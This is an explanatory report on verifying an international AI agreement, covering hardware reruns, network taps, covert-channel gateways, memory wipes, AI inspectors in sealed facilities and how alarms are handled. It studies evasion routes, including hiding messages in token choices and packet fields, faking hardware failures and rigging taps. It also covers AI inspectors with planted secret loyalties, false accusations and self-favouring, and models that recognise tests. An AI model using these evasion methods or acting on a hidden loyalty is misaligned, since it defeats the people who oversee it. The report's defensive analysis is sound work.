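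### Why a rerun may not match exactly

Computers round numbers, so the order in which a chip adds them can change the total. For example, a chip that keeps three digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice gets 100, because it rounds down each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips add billions of numbers, and often change the order depending on how many users' requests they are processing together. The differences are tiny, but occasionally they change which token the model picks, and every later token in the answer may then change too.

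DiFR, a method that Karvonen and colleagues published in 2025, allows for these differences. A language model gives each possible next token a score, then uses random numbers to choose among the likely ones. Under DiFR, the verifier uses the same random numbers as the operator, feeds the operator's recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model, and checks whether the copy would have picked each token. If it would have picked a different one, the operator's token should have been a very close second. Frequent or large gaps suggest that the operator ran a different model or a version of the declared one that takes less compute. One mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison, because the verifier follows the recorded answer instead of generating its own.

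Any tolerance for honest differences also lets the operator hide messages by choosing between tokens that would both pass. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, based on an earlier study of inference checking, that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak about 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer, but the researchers expect it to be the largest leak remaining in their design.

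The best remedy is to make reruns match exactly. Chips of the same type already give identical results when they run the same software and process the same number of requests together, so the operator could log these settings for the verifier to reproduce. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has also released software that gives the same result however many requests the chips process together, apparently with little loss of speed. With exact matching, the verifier could treat any difference as a fault to investigate, and the operator could no longer hide messages in its choice of tokens.

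### A gateway for rivals that distrust each other's chips

The processor that computes the hashes has to read everything the data centre sends and receives, so neither side would trust one that the other supplied. The information barriers for warheads had the same problem. The two sides also couldn't easily build a chip that both trusted. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes how researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon.

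The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose does not need a shared chip. The verifier supplies the hashing processor, and all its output passes through an optical splitter, a simple component that divides the light in a fibre into two identical copies. The operator receives one copy, recomputes the hashes and confirms that the processor sent nothing else.

The verifier's processor might still hide a message in the timing or shape of its light pulses. To prevent this, the operator's device receives the hashes and resends them on its own schedule. Another splitter lets the verifier check that this device hasn't altered the hashes. Each side has to trust only its own electronics and some optical parts with no software, which either side can take apart.

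The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding results in ordinary traffic. Every packet carries addressing information, some of which the sender can choose freely. A sender can transmit one bit of a secret message by choosing port number 5000 instead of 5001. The gateway overwrites such fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the numbers nor the timing carries information.

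Neither side can pick the random numbers alone, because it could use them to send messages. Each side's device therefore commits to a number, both devices then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines the two. The result is random as long as one side chose honestly, and both sides can check the outgoing packets to confirm that the gateway used it.

A verifier might also try to recover the operator's data from the hashes by hashing likely phrases until one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could recover meaningful sequences of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing a hundred packets together, would solve the problem.

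They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration device, but so far it is only a design. Some of its parts already work in demanding settings. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the German stock exchange uses taps built around reprogrammable chips.

The two sides may not trust the machines that rerun the work either. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* suggests that each side rerun it on its own machines and that the two sides compare results before releasing an answer. A side could even use fast AI chips it doesn't trust, provided it gives them the inputs but not the output the operator claims, and then compares the outputs on a simple device it does trust. A sabotaged chip can't copy an output it hasn't received, although an operator might try to hide that output in the inputs.

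### Attestation, cryptographic proofs and memory wipes

Attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about itself with its secret key, as in a location check, would make much of this rerunning unnecessary if both sides trusted the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that existing chips can prove that they are genuine Nvidia products with the latest security updates. A related technology, confidential computing, can prove what code is running in a protected part of the chip.

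The signature takes almost no computing, but it is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer. China's regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, and Washington would be at least as suspicious of a signature from a Huawei chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that on-chip security features offer the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but warns that states might have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

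A chip could also keep a trustworthy count of its own operations, which would suit a cap on training compute very well. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but they were made to find software faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. Ansari rates a secure version as "requires R&D" and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to put enough of the new chips into use.

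Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust either the chips or an inspection facility. A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's parameters. The mathematics makes a false proof practically impossible to construct. However, these proofs are slow to generate. For a model with 13 billion parameters, one proof takes about 803 seconds on one chip, roughly 800 times as long as the chip would need to answer the request.

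Checking only a sample of answers keeps even this computation manageable. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* works through the example of 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day. One hundred extra chips could produce about 11,000 proofs daily. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the answers were false. Extrapolating from much smaller models, the post estimates that each proof for a model a hundred times larger would need ten times as much computation, so the same assurance would take 1,000 chips, or 0.5 per cent of the fleet.

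Proving an entire training run is much further away. Ansari lists cryptographic proof of training among the mechanisms that a treaty would need most and that are least mature. Existing systems mostly prove inference. They also replace the chips' arithmetic with a form that is easier to prove, so the proof may not exactly match what the chips did.

A memory wipe is meant to destroy the results of hidden work. As Amodo's *Memory Wipes* explains, the verifier sends enough random numbers to fill the machine's memory, then asks for them back. A machine that still holds a secret model doesn't have room for all the numbers, so it can't return them correctly. The verifier also has to disconnect the machine from others, or time its replies, so that the machine can't fetch the numbers from somewhere else.

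Wiping the working memory of a group of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and wiping their built-in drives would take hours, according to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*. A 30-minute wipe once a day would take 2 per cent of the chips' time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping every few minutes, to erase a newly trained model before the operator can use it. Wiping that often would require a much faster method, or one that wiped only part of the memory.

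### What the pilots have shown

Some of this equipment is now in development. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME in August, describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Two companies doing such work, Amodo and Lucid Computing, have published descriptions of their projects.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot recomputation system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It has not reported results for the whole system, but it has tested several parts. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* tested whether an ordinary server could hash the traffic on a link carrying 400 gigabits a second. Two algorithms kept up when packets were at least 1,500 bytes long, but none kept up with the smallest packets, which can arrive at 595 million a second on a full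 link. The newest data centre links are four times as fast, and Amodo says hashing their traffic is difficult with current hardware.

The two successful algorithms may not suit the gateway. Both rely on a secret key, which the operator needs to recompute the hashes, but anyone who knows the key may be able to make false data match a recorded hash. The gateway therefore needs an algorithm that is secure without a secret key, and the one Amodo tested kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes. Cankaya and colleagues expect a reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 to handle the full 400 gigabits, but Amodo hasn't tested one yet.

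Amodo also tried memory wipes on a tray of H200 chips and ran into practical problems. For example, the chips' software manages memory for the user, which makes it hard to be sure that the random numbers have filled all of it.

The startup Lucid Computing is concentrating on attacks against verification systems. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, where two servers with eight H100 chips each will run real work. The equipment is meant to verify where the chips are, which model they have loaded and whether their activity matches a signed list of jobs. It relies mainly on attestation, power readings and network measurements, and Lucid plans to add recomputation.

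The institute will choose how to attack the system without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. This is a much better test than one the builder designs. Lucid aims to estimate computing from power use to within 10 per cent of measured values. That would be good for a prototype, but at a site with 100,000 chips, an error of that size could hide the work of 10,000.

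Lucid has published plans and targets for this testbed, but no results from the attacks. It acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has solved how to scale up to 100,000. It also cites Amodo's assessment that, in the wider field, the algorithms have advanced well but the security of recomputation servers and the installation of taps are "not on track". Nobody had begun independent attacks on a recomputation system.

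### How a clean audit could be wrong

The gateway makes it hard to get the results of hidden computing out of a data centre, but it doesn't stop the computing itself, and some valuable results are very small. A month of secret experiments might show that one training method works better than another, which takes a single bit to report. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 200,000 chips could send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures and choosing when each one cut off an answer. That is enough for a couple of sentences a day, though smuggling out a one-terabyte model at that rate would take millions of years.

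Results can also leave by a route with no tap, such as a radio signal, a power line or a drive in an employee's pocket. The design depends on guards and sensors to prevent this. Training is harder to enclose than inference because it needs many more chips to work together. The tapped area can be as small as a few hundred chips for inference, but for training it may have to include the whole cluster, or the verifier may have to tap the much busier links between the chips.

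Some violations would produce traffic that passes through the tap and matches the rerun exactly. An operator could invent customers, have an approved model answer their questions, and use the answers to train a forbidden model at a secret site. The rerun would confirm that the approved model wrote the answers, but a person or an AI inspector would have to read them to suspect their purpose.

Compromised equipment is harder to notice. An attacker can practise on copies of the taps in private and use only the methods that work reliably. Disabling a tap would leave an obvious gap in the hashes, so a careful attacker would make the tap produce false hashes instead. Using several simple taps from different suppliers and comparing their hashes would make this deception harder, unless all the taps shared a flaw. The verifier could also send the chatbot questions as an ordinary customer, then check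 that those conversations appear in the record.

A trusted cluster may also be too small to rerun enough work. Checking chatbot answers takes little computing because each one is short. But suppose a site with 100,000 chips carries out ten training runs at once, each on 10,000 chips, and logs them in one-hour segments. A trusted cluster of 100 equally fast chips would need about four days to rerun one segment. At seven segments a month, it would have only a 7 per cent chance of catching an operator that falsified 1 per cent of its segments. Rerunning 300 a month would take more than 4,000 chips.

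If each segment lasted ten seconds, the same 100 chips could rerun 300 of them in less than four days. But the operator would have to save the full state of each model every ten seconds, or the verifier would have to start from an earlier save and repeat everything since. A very large model might not fit in the memory of 100 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists trusted clusters among what states still need to build. If a cluster is too small, every rerun may match simply because there are so few, so the verifier should report how many reruns it completed as well as how many matched.

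## Using AI systems as inspectors

Rerunning a declared job can confirm that the operator recorded it truthfully, but it can't show what the job was for. Somebody has to read the records to find that out, and no government wants a rival's officials reading them. An AI system could instead read the code, logs or research notes in a sealed facility and answer one question that both governments had agreed on. The facility would then erase the system.

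An inspector of this kind could matter most for limits on research, because chip monitoring can easily miss prohibited research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher lists 28 checks on research, including AI code review. AI systems may come to do most AI research, and Scher notes that monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

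### From an agreed question to an erased inspector

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposed using a capable model as the trusted third party between people who don't trust each other. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customer data insecurely, and the company wants to protect its code. The two sides agree on a model and the exact wording of its instructions, and the system can output only "YES" or "NO".

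*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, describes a sealed facility for checking records between hostile states. Together, the two designs suggest this procedure:

1. Both governments examine the model and record a digital fingerprint of its parameters, so that nobody can swap it later.
2. They fix the question, the files that the inspector may open and the answers it may give. They might ask whether a piece of code trains a model by a method that is not on the approved list, and allow "yes", "no" or "unsure".
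3. The operator brings the records to the facility, where software confirms that they match the hashes the verifier already holds.
4. The inspector reads the records. A simple program outside the model blocks any output except a permitted answer.
5. The facility gives the answer to both governments, then wipes the inspector's memory and its copies of the records.

The last step prevents an inspector from carrying one company's secrets into its next inspection. Shumailov and colleagues imagine building a single model into a chip that the parties could x-ray, shield from radio signals and switch off between uses. They wrote in January 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 had no built-in way to guarantee a clean memory, so users would have to isolate the chips and cut their power. Governments that can't verify each other's chips could each run the inspector on their own machines inside the facility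 and compare the answers, as with reruns.

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which an inventor can't sell an idea without describing it, but the buyer may then steal it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) shows that the inventor could safely disclose the idea to AI agents that negotiate inside secure hardware. Because the agents make mistakes, the design caps how much the buyer's agent can spend and sets a minimum offer the inventor's agent can accept, which preserves most of the benefit. An AI agreement could similarly limit the consequences of any one answer from an AI inspector.

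### How much a short answer can leak

If an inspector may choose from *m* answers to each of *k* questions, its answers can reveal at most

*k* × log₂(*m*) bits.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) allows 40 questions with four possible answers (true, false, unsure and error), so the answers can reveal at most 80 bits. A one-terabyte model contains eight trillion bits, so smuggling it out through one yes-or-no answer a day would take about 22 billion years.

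This limit doesn't depend on the inspector's honesty, because the program outside the model enforces it. But it has to apply to the total across all inspections. One inspection limited to 80 bits can't reveal all of a 256-bit encryption key, but four such inspections could. The time an answer takes can also carry information, so Rowstron suggests releasing every answer after a fixed delay, such as 20 minutes.

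An AI inspector could leak some valuable secrets through a single bit, such as whether it makes an accusation. In a comment on *Auditor in a Box* (2026), a post describing a prototype AI auditor, a reader points out that a rigged inspector could look for a particular training technique and make a false accusation whenever it found it. The accusation would fail on appeal, but the rival who rigged the inspector would have learned that the inspected company uses the technique.

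Longer answers are much harder to control. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a system that answers open questions about private documents. They found that a model inside secure hardware can still reveal the documents in its answers. After they trained their model to resist this and added a component that rewrites revealing answers, very little leaked, and performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points. Between rival states, a fixed list of answers would still be safer because its protection doesn't depend on how well the model was trained.

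### What the first trials found

Rowstron, who works at the British research agency ARIA, tested an AI auditor on 21 published computer science papers and their code. One AI agent had the paper and planned the questions. A second read the code and could reply only with one of four permitted answers. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

The system classified the code as implementing the paper in 18 cases, partly implementing it in two and not implementing it in one. Rowstron read the three exceptions and agreed with the system. When Rowstron paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the system found a mismatch all 21 times. It also found that a draft of the paper described a limit on questions, but Rowstron's own code did not have one.

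The system was much less consistent on questions of judgement, such as whether the code seemed complete or was good enough for commercial use. Those answers shouldn't depend on the choice of paper, but 18 of 63 changed between the two runs. The system also judged one codebase complete, although a second AI tool found that its source files were empty shells. An agreement should therefore rely on questions such as whether code changes a model's parameters, rather than whether it is dangerous.

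The second tool agreed with every answer about whether the code matched the paper, but both systems used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and could have made the same mistakes. Rowstron also only simulated the secure hardware, and sent the code to Google's model over the internet because smaller models that could run locally performed worse. The trial is therefore evidence that an AI auditor can read code well, but not that it can do so while keeping the code secret.

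The *Auditor in a Box* prototype runs on secure hardware, with a model whose parameters are public. Both parties sign a plan that lists every step, and a filter rejects questions outside the plan. But the demonstration lets anyone log in as either party, and no adversary has seriously tried to break it.

Some organisations have gone further with partners they trust. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, describes a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used confidential computing, and argues that the method could work at scale today. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, however, calls confidential AI monitoring technologically difficult because the most useful versions may need very high reliability.

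### Who trains the inspector?

If an American company trained the AI inspector, Beijing would worry that the inspector might invent violations by Chinese companies or overlook violations by American ones. Washington would have the same worry about a Chinese inspector. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it encountered a particular situation, then favour the developer's government.

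Testing the finished model is a poor way to rule out a secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted loyalties in small models. Black-box tests missed them unless the tester knew whom the model served, and screening the training data worked better. A government asked to accept a rival's AI inspector should therefore want to see how the rival trained it.

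The two governments could also train an inspector together. Each would screen the data and could rerun parts of the training to confirm that nothing else was added. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) finds that verification methods may be well suited to joint work. The inspector would probably be less capable than the best commercial models, since neither government would want to share its most advanced training methods.

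The verifier and the operator need different assurances. The verifier needs a model it trusts to notice violations. The operator needs to know that only the permitted answer can leave the room, and that it can challenge a false accusation. The comment on *Auditor in a Box* therefore suggests that the verifier could bring a model the operator hasn't examined, so that the operator couldn't practise deceiving it. But the operator would then have to let an unknown program read its most valuable files and rely entirely on the facility to contain it, which is a lot to ask of a military laboratory.

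### Shaping what the inspector reads

An operator could mislead even a perfectly loyal AI inspector by withholding files, inventing records or planting text that manipulates the model. Scher identifies two separate difficulties with AI code review. The verifier must ensure that the right review happens every time, and that the reviewing AI is competent, resists manipulation and doesn't sabotage the check.

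In Rowstron's design, manipulation leaves evidence. The operator fixes a fingerprint of every file before the questions begin, and both sides sign a running record of what the auditor reads. Planted text might still produce a clean result, but the operator would have signed a record of the file that contained it.

However, only the operator can decrypt the detailed log, so an operator that cheated would control the best evidence of it. A court could order the log's release in a dispute between companies, but no court could force the United States or China to release one. An agreement would have to specify what happens if either country refuses.

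If the model is public, an operator can also rehearse on a private copy until a deception works. *Auditor in a Box* suggests picking at random from several approved models at the last moment, so that a deception has to work on all of them. Each side could also add its own secret detector for manipulative text, as long as the detector can't change the files or send out more than a small amount of information.

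Missing records may be a bigger problem than manipulated ones, since a researcher's notebook may never pass through a network tap. The comment on *Auditor in a Box* proposes connecting the inspector to the data centre so that it can make its own queries. Forethought's version would request files that seemed to be missing, and report both its findings and how good its access was.

An operator might go further and build a convincing fake of its whole computer system. The inspector could judge whether the system was real only from the information it received. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) studies the related problem of how AI agents respond to evidence that their surroundings are secure. Forethought proposes building prototypes that try to detect a fake environment and measuring how often they succeed.

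Even honest answers about one set of files don't show whether the company has others. *Auditor in a Box* therefore keeps a role for human auditors, who would return regularly to confirm that the company still uses the inspected code and to look for activity the automated checks don't cover.

### How often the inspector would be wrong

Language models can fail at checks that ordinary software does perfectly. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, whether a network's points were coloured so that no two connected points had the same colour. It was right only 35 per cent of the time, but was better at writing a program to do the check. Current models are far more capable, but an AI inspector should still use ordinary code for anything with an exact definition, such as adding up the operations in a training run.

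An AI inspector also has to report when it can't determine the answer. In Rowstron's trial, the auditor could answer "unsure", yet it still reported flawed custom cryptography in two projects where the second AI tool found no sign of it. At least one of the tools was wrong each time, and in an arms control inspection a confident error like this could lead to a false accusation. Before choosing a model, the verifier should therefore measure how often the model guesses instead of answering "unsure".

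Language models that grade work also tend to prefer their own output. As companies use AI for more of their programming, an AI inspector will increasingly review code written by the same model or a closely related one. It might then favour its developer's code even if nobody had deliberately made it biased.

People may also find it hard to supervise an AI inspector. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer, so a supervisor can't be sure that the inspector's explanation gives the real reason.

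Small error rates matter at the scale of a data centre. According to *A system overview*, a verification system would screen millions of jobs a day, even if it checked only a sample. An inspector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand permitted jobs would produce 1,000 false alarms per million. If each reviewer could clear 20 a day, a system screening a million permitted jobs a day would need 50 reviewers.

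### Rival inspectors, older models and planted violations

Using several inspectors can reduce errors if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three inspectors gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If half of each inspector's mistakes are shared by all three, that rises to almost 6 per cent. A comment on *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches*, another version of Forethought's article, warns that systems built on the same class of models may share failures and favouritism.

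Inspectors from rival makers would be less likely to share a loyalty, but someone has to decide what happens when they disagree. If an American and a Chinese inspector both had to report a violation, either could protect its own side by staying silent. If one report were enough, either could make false accusations. The comment on *Auditor in a Box* suggests using five models from five countries and a majority vote, so that three would have to collude to pass on a secret or a false result, though the United States and China would then argue about which other three countries to include.

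An older model has some of the appeal of the 1970s processor that physicists used in their warhead detector. If its maker published it years before the negotiations, nobody could have designed it to cheat on that particular agreement, although it might still contain a more general bias. A smaller model is also easier to run on simple machines that each side can build. But an older, smaller model will miss more, and a potential cheater will have had years to study it.

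People could review whatever the inspector flags, but this weakens the protection of secrets. If every flag lets foreign officials open a file, an inspector that secretly serves its maker could flag the files its maker most wants to see. The review would then reveal much more than the inspector's one-bit answer.

*Auditor in a Box* proposes resolving most alarms before any person opens a file. The accused party could correct an error in the data or propose a second question whose answer would clear the party, and the AI inspector would check the response inside the facility. A public log would record every rejected appeal, which would expose an operator that kept changing its files until one version passed. People could then review only the cases still in dispute.

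The verifier can also mix known violations into the records and count how many the inspector catches. If the inspector catches all 60 of 60, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that the inspector misses fewer than 5 per cent of similar violations. Rowstron's 21 wrong papers were a test of this kind, but at the same confidence level, a perfect score on 21 cases is consistent with a miss rate of up to 13 per cent. The wrong papers were also easy to spot, because the code and the paper described entirely different systems.

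The facility should add the planted violations after the records leave the operator, so that the operator can't treat them differently. Like the test signals for power monitors, the planted violations should be as realistic as possible, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Even realistic tests won't reveal a model's hidden loyalty unless they happen to include the situation that activates it.

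### Would a state accept a machine's accusation?

Rival states have rarely relied on neutral inspectors. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examines 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. Agreements among several states used treaty bodies or other outside organisations for nearly half of theirs. By this precedent, Washington and Beijing would be more likely to use two national inspectors than one neutral AI system.

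In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system could help members collect, compare and interpret information, but couldn't create inspection powers they hadn't agreed to.

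A one-word accusation would also be hard to use. The accused government could blame a software fault, and the accuser would have no evidence to show its allies, because the inspector would have deleted its copy of the records. A government would probably accept an answer that required it to explain itself more readily than one that counted as a verdict. It might also accept a favourable answer more readily than an accusation. If the verifier's own inspector had read the records and found nothing, the verifier would have a reason for confidence that the operator's word couldn't provide.

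### Could AI enforce the agreement?

A more ambitious proposal would give AI the power to punish violations as well as detect them. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly. The goals of human institutions shift as members die or change their minds, but an AI institution could keep exact copies of its instructions, compare them for errors and restore any that had changed. Finnveden et al. think such institutions could pursue the same goals for at least millions of years.

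In principle, this could solve the commitment problem, because a government that expected to become stronger could help build an enforcer that would hold it to its promises. The enforcer would also be the guarantor that an agreement between the United States and China otherwise lacks. Walter's three conditions for a believable guarantor were an interest in peace, the strength to punish either side and a visible sign of resolve. Designers could try to build the first and third into the enforcer.

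An AI enforcer's power would have to come from the governments. To be strong enough to punish both superpowers, it would need control of weapons, chips or infrastructure that neither could take back. If its makers had misunderstood its goals, or one side had secretly made it loyal to itself, the other side might have no way to recover. The governments would also have to trust each other during the handover, when seizing the half-built system might give one of them the kind of decisive advantage the agreement was supposed to prevent.

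A weaker enforcer could control only the chips covered by the agreement. These chips might need a new digital licence every month, which the system would issue only if the inspectors had found no violation. This would make penalties quick and predictable, but an inspector's mistake could shut down a compliant country's data centres. In the earlier deterrence example, treating the first alarm as proof raised the detection rate needed to deter cheating from 40 to 68 per cent. Automatic enforcement would therefore need a much more reliable inspector than a system in which an alarm only starts an investigation.

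## Deciding what an alarm means and responding to it

Even if alarms only start investigations, a verifier that receives thousands of alarms can't investigate each one, so it needs to know how many are likely to be real. Both governments also need to agree beforehand on what happens after a real alarm.

### Why most alarms may be false

Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. Suppose a verifier uses it at sites that are allowed to run only inference, and 100 of every 10,000 samples come from forbidden training. The detector catches 99 of those 100 and also flags 303 of the 9,900 permitted samples. Only 99 of the 402 alarms are real, so about three in four are false. If only one sample in 10,000 is a violation, about one alarm in 310 is real.

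The number of alarms is also a problem. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the true figure for the site could plausibly be anywhere from 300 to 63,000 an hour. But chips doing the same job would tend to raise alarms together, so thousands of alarms might have only a few causes to investigate.

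### Reducing false alarms, and the time it takes

The simplest remedy is to wait for repeated flags. Suppose a verifier applies Kimpson's rule, which requires three flags in five successive samples, to Rahman and Tajdari's detector. If the detector's errors were independent, its false alarm rate would fall from 3.06 per cent per sample to 0.03 per cent per group of five. About 97 per cent of alarms would then be real, with a delay of two and a half minutes.

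However, an unusual but permitted job will probably look just as unusual 30 seconds later. If half of the false alarms came from jobs that the detector flagged every time, only about 40 per cent of alarms would be real, and more repetition wouldn't help.

Kimpson and colleagues used a more careful form of repetition with their simulated data centre meter. They compared each five-minute recording with 5,000 recordings of permitted work and calculated the share, p, that scored at least as high. They multiplied a running total by 1/(2√p) after each recording and raised an alarm when the total passed 1,000. A recording at the top 1 per cent mark multiplies the total by 5, while one in the middle multiplies it by 0.7. Five recordings in a row at the top 1 per cent mark would raise an alarm after 25 minutes.

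This rule keeps the chance of a false alarm at about one in 1,000 however long the verifier watches. But disguised training takes longer to catch. For the most effective disguise, the detection rate was 44 per cent after one hour, 75 per cent after six and 87 per cent after a full day. The running total also shrinks during permitted work, so the verifier would have to restart it regularly to notice a violation that began later. With daily restarts and the simulated rate of three false alarms in 2,000 days, 1,000 sites would produce about 550 false alarms a year.

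A second sensor helps most if its mistakes differ from the first's. Suppose a meter on the building's power supply catches 90 per cent of violations and flags 5 per cent of permitted work, independently of the detector on the chip. When both raise an alarm, the chance of a real violation rises from 25 to 85 per cent. But if the verifier ignores alarms raised by only one sensor, a cheater has to fool only one of them. A sensible compromise is to let either sensor trigger a simple check, but require alarms from both before taking a more serious step.

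The verifier can also investigate in stages. The table below shows what would happen to the 402 alarms from the first example if each later stage passed on 95 per cent of real violations and 10 per cent of false alarms. These rates are illustrative.

| Stage | Time since the sample began | Real violations left | False alarms left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector flags a sample | 30 seconds | 99 | 303 | 25% |
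| Software compares it with the declared jobs | 1 hour | 94 | 30 | 76% |
| Trusted machines rerun the declared job | 1 week | 89 | 3 | 97% |

The extra stages remove 300 false alarms but miss ten real violations and take a week. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform 6 × 10^25 operations. That is 60 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but only 6 per cent of a limit of 10^27. Under a low limit, the operator would therefore have to pause a disputed job during the investigation. Developers routinely save their progress during training, so an honest operator could resume later, though it would lose the use of its chips for a week.

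### From an alarm to an accusation

Kimpson compares an alarm from the monitor to what nuclear inspectors call an anomaly, which starts an inquiry but isn't a finding of cheating. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declaration.

How sure a government should be before it responds depends on the cost of being wrong. Let B be the benefit of responding to a real violation, and H the harm of responding to an innocent party. A response is worthwhile if the probability that the violation is real is greater than

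H / (H + B).

Asking for an explanation does little harm. If B is 20 times H, a 5 per cent probability of a violation is enough, so even an unchecked alarm justifies asking. If B and H are equal for a trade penalty, the probability must be above 50 per cent. If the harm of bombing an innocent country's data centre is 50 times the benefit of stopping a real violation, a government would need to be 98 per cent sure, which is more certainty than all three stages in the table provide.

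Private consultation is therefore a good place to start. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the United States and Russia resolved disputes over START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, through diplomacy and a joint commission that met in confidence. Confidential talks make it easier for a government to correct a violation without admitting it. An AI agreement would need to set a deadline for these talks, because a cheater could keep training while they continued.

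If the explanation is unconvincing, the verifier may want to visit the site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can request a challenge inspection of another member, which can't refuse and may get as little as 12 hours' notice. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, but it has to let inspectors into the disputed area within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

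No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that formal challenges go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. An accuser might also have to reveal intelligence, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. When Syria used chemical weapons, the organisation that implements the convention sent fact-finding missions instead. Its members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, years after the first attacks.

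The right to inspect suspect sites can deter cheating even if nobody has used it. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) accounts for the effect of inspections on both the chance of detection and the value of a violation to the cheater. For example, an operator that might have to admit inspectors within days would need to keep a secret cluster small or easy to disguise, which would make it less useful. This effect probably weakens once governments expect that nobody will ask for an inspection.

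The United States and China would be more willing to accuse each other than most members of the Chemical Weapons Convention are, so they might request too many inspections rather than too few. A fixed quota would help. New START, the successor to START I, let each side conduct up to 18 inspections a year without accusing the other of anything.

Inspectors who confirm a violation still have to find out who was responsible. The chips might be in one country, belong to a company from another and be rented by a customer from a third. A government that did not order a prohibited training run can show this by stopping it, opening the company's records and letting inspectors confirm that the operator has deleted the model. If the government had ordered the run, it could still take these steps once caught, but it would give up much of what it had gained.

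### Iklé's question

A confirmed violation must also have consequences that hurt the violator. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that people debating arms control focused too much on detection and too little on what happens afterward. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) examined four possible consequences: a reaction by world opinion, a political response by the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that went further.

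Iklé developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", and was pessimistic about most of these consequences. He expected little from world opinion because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would affect cautious violators more than reckless ones, and the injured country might drop them to protect other policies. Restoring the earlier military balance would leave the cheater no worse off than if there had been no agreement. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes Iklé's summary of the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Iklé concluded that the injured country had to be willing to go further than restoring the balance, even though this meant spending more on defence and risking a more intense arms race.

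In Gan's model of an AI pause, the only penalty for a violation is the restorative one, a return to open racing, and deterrence requires a 32 per cent chance of detection. An additional penalty that doubled the total would lower the required chance to 19 per cent.

Penalties also require evidence that convinces other countries. Roberts describes how convincing them became harder after 1961. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration failed to persuade critics that a pharmaceutical factory it had bombed in Sudan was making weapons. Roberts adds that governments may find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishment.

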